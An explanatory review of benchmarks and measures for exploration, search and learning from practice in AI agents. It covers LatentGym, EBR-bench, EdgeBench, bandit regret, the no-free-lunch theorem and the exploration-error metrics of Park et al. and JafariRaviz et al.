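In one series, the hidden number was always 592, 781 or 926, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still began its ninth task with a binary search over the whole range. In another, the number was always between 1,400 and 2,400. By its tenth task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had noted that all the earlier answers were between 1,461 and 2,278, but it still guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range. In some games, giving the models a full description of the pattern lowered their scores, because they applied it too rigidly or broke the game's other rules to follow it.

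Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring an unmentioned pattern isn't obviously a mistake, since a careful agent may prefer not to assume things its instructions leave out. A test without hints therefore measures both how inclined an agent is to look for patterns and how well it can find them. The models in these examples are also well behind the best current ones.

LatentGym separates gathering evidence from using it by means of a hand-off. Agent *A* plays the first *K* tasks of a series, and agent *B* then takes over with the complete record of what *A* did and saw. Call the reward from the remaining tasks *R*(*A* → *B*). If *C* is some fixed reference agent, two differences compare *B* with *A*:

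- better at gathering evidence: *R*(*B* → *C*) − *R*(*A* → *C*)
- better at using evidence: *R*(*C* → *B*) − *R*(*C* → *A*)

Mittal and colleagues used this to compare two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained one on isolated tasks and the other on series of ten related tasks, with a reward for the whole series. Over ten number-guessing tasks, the series-trained version earned a total reward of 5.78, compared with 3.36 for the version trained on isolated tasks and 2.23 for the original model. Having the series-trained version use the evidence raised the later reward by 13% to 30%, depending on the hand-off point and the reference agent. Having it gather the evidence raised the later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%. Most of its advantage in this game came from using evidence already in the record, though the balance was different in other games.

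Some of what the series-trained model learned carried over to hidden patterns absent from its training, where it earned 26% more on average than the model trained on isolated tasks. A model trained on three games also beat the original model by 14% on a fourth game.

These results also show why evaluators need to look at both total reward and how reward changes from the first task to the last. In the word game Hangman, the original model improved by 33% over the tasks, while a model trained only on other games improved by just 5%. Yet the trained model earned more in total, 5.65 against 4.68. The original had started so low that a modest rise looked large. Conversely, an agent that starts near the maximum has little room to improve, however well it plays. Training on isolated Wordle tasks raised total reward from 2.54 to 3.26, but reward now fell by 61% between the first task and the last.

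### Rules that change without notice

In the tests described so far, the rule stays the same throughout. Under rule drift, it changes partway through, and the agent isn't told. A good memory can then do harm, because the agent has to notice that what it learned earlier is out of date.

*AdaExploreBench* tests how agents adapt to feedback when making decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The agent sees a case described by several numbers and picks one of four actions, ordered from the mildest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action from only some of the numbers. The agent knows the four general forms the rule can take, such as a weighted sum or a set of conditions that must all hold, but not which form applies. Before each batch of scored cases, it may probe the rule by inventing cases and seeing how well every action would have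 done. At some point the rule starts using a different number in place of one of the old ones, and reverses the effect of another.

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices nearly as good as the best one. It ranges from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibrated accuracy of 8.1 and picked the best action in 30.7% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing among four actions.

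Each of the benchmark's four settings changes one thing:

- *Default*: the rule drifts, the agent decides how much to probe, and the software deletes finished cases from its record, leaving only the payoffs and the agent's own probes.
- *Stationary*: the rule never changes.
- *Evidence-given*: finished cases stay in the record, so evidence builds up without any probing.
- *Forced-probe*: the agent has to make a minimum number of probes before every batch.

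Removing the drift raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average, and keeping the finished cases raised it by 9.4. Forcing the agents to probe lowered it by 2.0, even though the average number of distinct probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8.

The 6.2-point gain is an average over models that differed widely. The weakest models gained less than a point, because a rule change doesn't hurt an agent that never learned the first rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points. Some of that gain may come from having one rule to learn instead of the default setting's two, rather than from avoiding an unexpected change. Scores after the rule change are a more direct measure. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost 26.9 points on average. By the last two batches, they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level.

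The evidence-given result suggests that models learn better from evidence they receive than from evidence they have to find. The finished cases may have been more useful because they were like the ones the agent would face next, whereas a probe covers whatever the agent thought to ask. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse in this setting. It cut back its own probing more than any other model did, and old evidence can mislead an agent that doesn't recheck it.

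The forced-probe comparison probably leaves out the two best performers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, because its starting figure of 33.9 probes matches the average for the other six models. For those six, more probing evidently didn't solve the problem.

The researchers also asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. Change recognition measures how well the differences between the two descriptions match what actually changed, with penalties for both missed and invented changes.

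| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition (%) | Distinct probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5 |

Change recognition is a better sign of success than the number of probes. It ranks the top four models correctly, while the number of probes ranks the top three in reverse. The difference between the measures is smaller than this suggests, because the number of probes still separates strong models from weak ones and change recognition misorders the bottom four. Change recognition is also closer to the outcome, since an agent that can say how the rule changed has already completed most of the task.

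Agents often failed to notice the change, giving the same description before and after it in 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible. They were better at spotting that a new number mattered than at realising that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement in full but missed the reversal, and it was the other way round in only 4.1%.

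### EBR-bench and the effect of practice

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around it because the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. The benchmark uses the game's opening segment, which takes an experienced player two to four hours.

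Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Models played the segment 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, could take notes, and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did no better at the end than at the beginning, and all three stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives an expert player achieved. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. A chart of final scores by release date would therefore have shown progress that did not come from learning through practice.

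The records of play help to explain this. In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5, which allows 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, enough for 7.7 rounds, and they didn't get better at avoiding it. They also experimented little. The main choices alone allow 32 types of deck, and the best may be worth twice as many points as the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and sometimes in all of them, in which case it got no feedback about the other types.

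Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested at the time that models would struggle even if somebody else did the learning for them. But the effect grew when Epoch later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow, so at least part of the original shortfall came from the guide. Such a guide is like an open-book condition, and it can show whether the agent is at fault only if its advice is concrete enough to act on.

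Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better control that Epoch has since added. An agent's "ablated learning score" is its best result in the last two of ten playthroughs, minus its best result in a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which it is told to score as highly as possible from the start. Both results are the better of two playthroughs, so taking the best favours neither.

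In July this learning score was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were gaining 2 to 3. In the newest results, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Calling them the first is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure for Opus 5.5, unless a gain in one setting didn't count. The July headline describes the models of mid-2026 and no longer holds for the best ones.

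The comparison with people needs care because Epoch can't make a person forget the game and start again. It instead calculated human learning by subtracting results in the first two playthroughs from results in the last two of the same run. The 13 people who finished the study knew their early games wouldn't count, which could exaggerate their improvement, although Epoch found no sign that anyone had deliberately wasted those games.

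A jump in scores can also come from one discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by using a single card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch considered this legitimate play but banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model finds one trick. Several other strong models scored about the same with and without the card.

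Memory settings can affect an agent's score as much as practice. When an agent's record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or 2.8 objectives, when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences are about as large as most of the learning scores, so an evaluator who uses different memory settings for two models can't attribute the gap between them to learning.

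Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, thought the set-up was holding the agents back. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes, and it recommended making the agents reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That choice is reasonable for judging a complete agent, but it means that a low learning score may reflect bad notes rather than a failure to understand the game.

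### EdgeBench's smooth curve

In the same month that Epoch reported no improvement, the research team ByteDance Seed reported in *EdgeBench* (2026) that agents improve steadily and predictably. The benchmark has 134 tasks, including repairing software, analysing scientific data, proving theorems and playing games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests at any time and submit work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns scores or comments.

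ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on every task, recorded the best score so far at each moment, and averaged the results. The averages follow a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of the ceiling at *t*_mid, 75% at three times *t*_mid and 90% at nine times *t*_mid. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

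The fit is extremely close, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours also predicted the rest to within about a point. ByteDance Seed derives the shape from a simple model in which a task consists of many small units of score, and each unit the agent has unlocked makes related ones easier to reach. If *x* is the share unlocked, progress is proportional to *x*, which helps, and to 1 − *x*, which is what remains:

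d*x* / d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search.

A close fit is weak evidence for this explanation. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Single tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps instead of following the curve. Because the best score so far can never fall, averaging hundreds of these scores will give a smooth rising line under many assumptions, including some in which the agent learns nothing.

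### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

The conflict must come from what the tests measured. Differences between models can't explain it, because both tests included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the difference between the two benchmarks' curves. EBR-bench's July charts showed the score of each playthrough, which can fall as well as rise, while EdgeBench showed the best score so far. An agent that scores between 3 and 7 at random would show no overall trend on EBR-bench's charts but a rising curve on EdgeBench's.

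What carries over from one attempt to the next is probably more important. An EdgeBench agent keeps its files, so if it has fixed 40 bugs by the sixth hour, those bugs stay fixed and it can spend the seventh hour on the next one. In Earthborne Rangers the game starts over, so earlier attempts can help the agent only through the knowledge in its notes and a summary of its experience.

Feedback on EdgeBench is also faster and more specific. An agent can change one thing, test it within minutes, and often learn which part of its work is weakest. An EBR-bench agent makes hundreds of connected choices before a playthrough ends, and it has to discover which objectives count. It can't tell from a poor result which choice caused it.

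Familiarity may also contribute. Epoch's interpretation in July was that models were still limited by what they had trained on, and training data contains far more about software than about an obscure board game. However, eight of EdgeBench's tasks are games, including well-known ones such as NetHack, and their average follows the same curve, so the contrast isn't simply between games and work.

### Learning or continued search?

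ByteDance Seed tested whether a rising best score could come from repeated tries, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. In one condition, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, and kept the best. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1.

This is the matched-budget control, and it rules out luck as the whole explanation. But learning doesn't account for all of the 6.9-point difference, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its feedback, while the restarted agent had to rebuild everything every two hours. On a task with thousands of lines of code, rebuilding alone could put the restarted agent behind. To separate the effect of feedback from that of saved work, an evaluator could give a fresh agent the files without the feedback history, or the lessons without the files.

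In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by 0.1 points or more. When the judge's component scores showed that the agent's estimates of the source's motion were the weakest part, the agent concentrated on them and raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour. It changed its behaviour because of feedback, and its results improved. But a fixed procedure of working on whichever part scores lowest would have produced much the same pattern, and that procedure, like binary search, wouldn't count as adaptation.

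ByteDance Seed also tried to separate learning from prior knowledge. It picked 18 tasks on which different models had similar first-attempt scores of about 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just submitting more. Still, two models can make equally poor first attempts but differ in how much they already know about fixing them, and a time limit favours models that run faster. The trend is therefore good evidence that agents make better use of a two-hour session than they did a year ago, but weaker evidence that they learn faster.

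EdgeBench's curve is therefore best read as progress on a task through search guided by feedback, with some benefit from accumulated experience. Testing whether the agent has become better at that kind of task requires a second task. An evaluator could give the agent a new problem of the same kind, let it keep its notes but not its files, and compare its performance with that of an agent that has no notes.

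## Searching well under a limited budget

The random version of the number-guessing game tests search alone. Search competence is the quality of an agent's choices about what to try next, compared with the best choices any agent could make with the same information and budget.

Agents that search more don't necessarily search better. *Unsatz* (2026) tests nine agents on scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds. DeepSeek and Kimi used 90% of their budgets on average, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved only about a third as many worlds. Solving a world requires both good experiments and sound conclusions, so some of that gap may come from drawing worse conclusions from equally good experiments. An agent can also search too much. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a spending limit, Claude Sonnet exceeded it on 74% of the cheap question-answering tasks and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4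 spent little on these tasks but often guessed from prior knowledge, and only 25% of its answers were right even under lenient marking.

### Regret

The oldest measure of search comes from the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not always picking the best arm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it for *T* rounds as

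Regret(*T*) = *T r*\* − Σₜ *r*(*a*ₜ) = Σₐ Δ(*a*) *N*(*a*)

Here *r*\* is the average reward of the best arm, and *r*(*a*ₜ) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round *t*. In the second form, Δ(*a*) is the gap between the best arm's average reward and arm *a*'s, and *N*(*a*) is the number of times the agent picked arm *a*.

Suppose three arms always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the agent has 20 rounds. If it tries each arm once and then stays with the best, its regret is 25 + 50 = 75. If it starts with the middle arm and never tries another, its regret is 20 × 25 = 500. The worst possible regret is 20 × 50 = 1,000, so the normalised values are 0.075 and 0.5.

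Regret compares the agent with somebody who knew the best arm from the start, so even an excellent searcher has some. A fairer comparison is with an algorithm that has a proven guarantee. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each arm with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, given the results so far. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a limit on its expected regret proportional to √(*KT* ln *T*), where *K* is the number of arms and *T* the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies this limit by about 14, but it multiplies the regret of an agent stuck on the wrong arm by 100.

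Regret counts every poor choice, which makes sense when the agent earns rewards as it searches. If only the best find matters, the gap between the best possible result and the agent's result is more useful. Let *R*\* be the best possible return, *R*ᶠ the best return available from what the agent discovered, and *R* the return it obtained. The split that *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* makes between poor exploration and poor exploitation is then

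*R*\* − *R* = (*R*\* − *R*ᶠ) + (*R*ᶠ − *R*)

where the first bracket is the exploration part.

### Probe efficiency and coverage

For tasks with a definite answer, an evaluator can compare the number of probes an agent used with the number it needed. Over *N* tasks, the exploration efficiency ratio is

efficiency = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task *i* and 0 if it didn't, *p*ᵢ is the number of probes it used, and *m*ᵢ is the number the best method needs. In the random guessing game, the best method averages 9.0 guesses and the stepping agent about 17.7, so the stepping agent's efficiency is roughly one half.

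Robot navigation has a similar measure, "success weighted by path length". *MLFM* (2025) reports it for a navigation system that explores for part of its time and then heads for its target. The system succeeded in 43.6% of trials whether it explored for 20% or 40% of the time, with similar path-weighted scores (16.3 and 16.9). At 80%, it went to the wrong object less often but ran out of time more often, and its success rate fell to 39.7% and its path-weighted score to 11.6.

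The factor *s*ᵢ matters because an agent that gives up on every hard task can look efficient on the rest. *You Know What I Mean* (2026), which tests whether agents can find what a speaker is referring to, counts unnecessary tool calls only in solved cases. Grok-4.1 averaged 0.38 of these calls. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 also made few tool calls, but its cautious exploration made it slightly less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, which searched more widely. Efficiency averaged over solved cases should therefore be reported with the success rate.

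Coverage is the share of an environment that the agent has examined. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures it by listing checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and possible actions, and counting the fraction that the agent finds. Models explored three text-based environments for up to 100 steps, with no other task. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found between 22% and 31%.

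To test whether coverage was useful, Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the explored environments. Its success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with Opus 4.5's notes and by 2.0 with GPT-4.1's, but fell by 0.7 to 2.2 with the small models' notes. Training can raise task scores while making exploration worse. When they trained Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose from 23.4% to 73.9%, but its coverage in free exploration fell from 28.5% to 18.8%.

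High coverage isn't always a sign of good search. Binary search tries at most ten of the 1,000 numbers, or 1%, and no method does better on average. Coverage is most informative when useful things are scattered and finding one gives little information about where the next one is.

### No free lunch

Binary search works because each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers. Without some such structure, no method would have an advantage. Wolpert and Macready proved this in 1997 in their "no-free-lunch" theorem. Let *f* be a function that gives the result of every possible probe, with finitely many probes and results. For any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never repeat a probe, and any sequence of results *d* after *m* probes,

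Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Averaged over all possible functions, all such search methods perform equally well by any measure that depends only on the results they obtain.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever an agent finds in the first box it opens, each of the others still has a 50% chance of holding a coin, so it doesn't matter which one it opens next. Whichever two boxes it opens, it finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements.

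Now suppose somebody fills the boxes from the right, which leaves four arrangements: no coins, one on the right, two on the right, or all three. An agent that opens the right-hand box first finds a coin in three of the four, while one that starts on the left does so in only one. In the other four arrangements, these numbers are reversed. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states the general result that a method that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on the rest.

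One objection is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible functions. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that most of those functions would never arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem, in which all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling which probe gives which result always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property. The guessing game would have it if the only replies were "right" and "wrong", and every order of guessing without repeats would then average 500.5 guesses. The replies "greater" and "less" remove the property and allow binary search to average 9.0.

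So some searchers can still be better than others in practice, but the theorem does mean that a search score is always relative to a family of problems, which the evaluator has to state. The evaluator should also choose a family in which careful search helps. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that repeating a single action would beat its exploring agent on 18 of the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions.

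### Bandits with misleading names

Early studies of exploration in language models mostly used bandit problems. *DORA Explorer* (2026) follows a set-up that Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced in 2024 and reports the share of runs in which a model never picks the best arm in the second half. This measure shows when a model has abandoned the best arm for good, which average reward can hide.

Unlike classical algorithms, language models start a bandit problem with expectations about the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) showed this by renaming the arms. In one version, the arms were fields and the model had to maximise the harvest. When the fields had random strings as names, OLMo-3.1 32B had a normalised regret of 0.47, compared with 0.15 for the classical algorithm UCB1. When the best field had a name like "Productive Grassland" and the worst a name like "Arid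 Desert", the model's regret fell to 0.01. Swapping those two names raised it to 0.97, close to the worst possible. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 0.15 in all three cases, but in a version about recommending clothes, misleading names raised its regret to 0.56.

The rewards were the same each time, and only the names changed. Relying on names helps a model only when they are informative, as they often are outside the laboratory. In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), methods that used a language model had the lowest regret on problems whose rewards depended on the meaning of text.

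### Park et al.: separating two kinds of error

The no-free-lunch theorem covers only methods that never repeat a probe. If the answer to a probe can't have changed, repeating it wastes budget in any family of problems, so an evaluator can count the repeat as a mistake without knowing the best strategy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built their measure on this idea in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*.

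Their agent moves around a hidden grid. At each step it learns its position, the directions in which it can move, and whether its cell contains a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, and a task may need all of them or just one of several. The prerequisites form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no task can depend on itself, even indirectly. Reaching a task's cell completes the task if its prerequisites are met; otherwise the agent has to return later. To succeed, the agent must complete a final goal task within three times as many steps as there are open cells. Tasks have random names, such as "D7UX", that give no clues about the tasks.

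Park and colleagues use "exploitation" in the reinforcement-learning sense. A task is *ready* if the agent knows where it is and has met its prerequisites. At every step, the measure works out which destinations would be productive:

| Situation | Productive destinations | Required action | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Explore | Exploration |
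| The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploit | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | The ready tasks' cells | Exploit | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any productive destination. This test fails when there are destinations on both sides, because an agent can walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", S = *c* + *e* + *n*. They compute it from the agent's moves since it last made progress by entering a new cell or completing a ready task:

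- *c* is the number of loops in the path, which equals the number of different links between cells it has used, minus the number of different cells, plus 1.
- *e* counts every crossing of a link beyond the second.
- *n* counts every visit to a cell beyond the second.

When there is more than one productive destination, a move that raises S is an error. The allowance of two lets an agent enter a dead end and come back without penalty. Entering a new cell always counts as progress and is never an error under the formula.

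### One path by hand

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent has visited cells 2, 3 and 4, and has just entered cell 2 for the first time. No task is ready, so it has to explore, and the productive destinations are cells 1 and 5. It then makes seven moves:

| Move | To cell | *c* | *e* | *n* | S | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
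| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | – | – | – | reset | No |

Every move brings the agent closer to cell 1 or cell 5, so only the stale score can reveal an error. On move 5, the agent crosses the link between cells 2 and 3 and visits cell 3, both for the third time, which raises *e* and *n*. On move 6, it crosses the link between cells 3 and 4 for the third time. *c* stays at zero because a straight corridor has no loops. On move 7, the agent enters a new cell, so the count starts again.

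The agent made two exploration errors in seven steps that required exploration, a rate of 0.29. If an ordinary task had been ready somewhere outside the corridor, both errors would also have counted as exploitation errors. The rule is stricter when the goal is ready, so if the goal were in cell 4, stepping from cell 3 back to cell 2 would immediately count as an exploitation error.

The measure is deliberately lenient. The agent could have gone from cell 2 to cell 1 in one move, so in a sense it wasted six moves, but the measure counts only two. This avoids penalising a strategy merely for being unusual. As a result, a low error rate shows that the agent avoided obvious waste, but not that it searched as well as possible.

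### Why success tracked exploration errors

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from early 2026 or earlier. They compared each model's success rate with the logarithm of its error rates. Exploration error accounted for nearly all the variation in success (R² = 0.947), and exploitation error for almost none (R² = 0.006).

Part of this follows from the design of the task, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. An agent must find the goal and enough of its prerequisites before completing it, so poor exploration directly limits success. An agent that finds almost nothing has few chances to make exploitation errors, so it can fail despite a low exploitation error rate. The result therefore shows that exploration was the bottleneck on these maps, but not that it matters more than rule use in general.

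The exploitation measure may also be weaker. When Park and colleagues changed the maps to require more exploration, GPT-4.1's exploration errors increased, as they should. Its exploitation errors were not as clearly related to how much exploitation the maps required.

The harness made a large difference. Park and colleagues added software that listed the visited cells, the reachable unvisited ones and the ready tasks. The agent's record already contained all of this, but GPT-4.1's success rate still rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Many of its apparent search errors were evidently failures to keep track of where it had been. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time but searched differently. In the second half of an episode, Gemini explored more, while Claude tended to head straight for the goal.

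### Failing to Explore

Park and colleagues' measure penalises repeated exploration, but an agent can also fail by settling too early for a mediocre result. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents three tasks designed to encourage this mistake. Each task gives the agent a fixed number of queries and scores only the best result it finds, as a fraction of the maximum.

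In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The main test has seven low hills, at most 5 units high, and one narrow peak 20 units high. An agent that settles on the highest of the low hills scores about a quarter of the maximum.

In TreeSearch, the agent explores a branching tree of 772 nodes with hidden rewards and can query only nodes next to ones it has already seen. Three of the first six branches are traps. Their rewards start at 2 and rise by 1 per step for six steps, then almost stop rising. Rewards on the three good branches start at 1 but rise by 4 per step, up to 45, so after one step they are ahead by 5 to 3. An agent could query the start of all six branches and one node beyond each, then follow the fastest-rising path to the end. This takes 22 queries, and the smallest budget is 36.

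In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of them are copies of one condition that requires four particular switches to be set correctly. Small changes to the settings give little guidance towards meeting it, but a random setting of all the switches meets it one time in 16.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple programs a few lines long. For HillSearch, the program uses 80% of its queries on random points across the range and the rest near the best one. For TreeSearch, it picks nodes at random but favours those whose parent had a high reward. For MaxSatSearch, it uses half its queries on random settings and then changes one switch at a time. With a budget of 48, the random half has a 79% chance of meeting the big condition. The table gives scores for one run of 48 queries, followed by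 the best of four separate runs of 12.

| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| Simple program (one run) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

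With a single run, the simple programs beat every model on every task. The ranking of the models also depends on the family of problems, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. The small model Qwen3-4B did worst on two tasks but far outscored GPT-5 on TreeSearch.

The records of failed runs show that the models committed early. In one HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch it followed a branch to the end whether or not the branch was good, and in MaxSatSearch it changed only a few switches at a time. The two models tested with larger budgets improved much less than the simple programs did. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) describes models similarly following a nearly straight line through the possible answers, which sometimes leads quickly to a good answer and sometimes commits the model to a poor direction.

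In this comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 only at its minimal reasoning setting. More reasoning might have helped it, although GPT-5 mini did worse on HillSearch with medium reasoning (0.58) than with minimal (0.77). They also wrote the simple programs knowing what kinds of trap the tasks contained. The programs show that good scores were possible within the budget, but not that they would beat a language model on other problems.

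### Separate runs and summaries

The second number in each cell of the table is usually higher, even though an agent can't carry what it learns from one of the four separate runs to another and could ask all the same questions in a single run. JafariRaviz and colleagues use these two facts to prove that splitting the budget can't improve on the best single run. Splitting can help only an agent that makes poor use of a long run.

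If *q*(*x*) is an agent's chance of success with budget *x*, splitting the budget into *p* runs helps when

1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))ᵖ > *q*(*x*)

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with 48 queries and 15% of the time with 12. Four independent 12-query runs also use 48 queries, but the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. The later queries of the long run add little because the agent has already committed to an approach, while each restart gives it a new chance to start with a better one.

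Restarts did worse on EdgeBench, where they discarded unfinished work, but in these three tasks an agent can build only on what it has learned. Comparing one long run with several short ones is therefore an easy way to test for early commitment, but only when restarting doesn't destroy useful work.

Summaries also improved scores. When JafariRaviz and colleagues periodically replaced Qwen2.5-7B's record with a summary, its score in the best settings rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new results, but the HillSearch version included unexplored gaps and a question about whether the agent was stuck near a low hill. Finding those gaps is part of searching, so some of the improvement came from the harness, as in Park and colleagues' experiment.

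### Do newer models search better?

The strongest models of late 2026 no longer lose so clearly to simple programs, but they don't always win by much. *ACED-Bench* (2026) gives agents a limited number of experiments to find a problem's cause and a way to fix it. In worlds with a single cause, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. A procedure that ranks the possible controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them scored 51, and choosing controls at random scored 13. Comparing the agent only with the random baseline would overstate how much its search skill added.

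Newer models can still stop searching too early. In the gem-combining game of *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Opus 5 overgeneralized from one failed combination, then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating the same plan. This is a single case, but the models in EBR-bench that kept to one type of deck had a similar problem.

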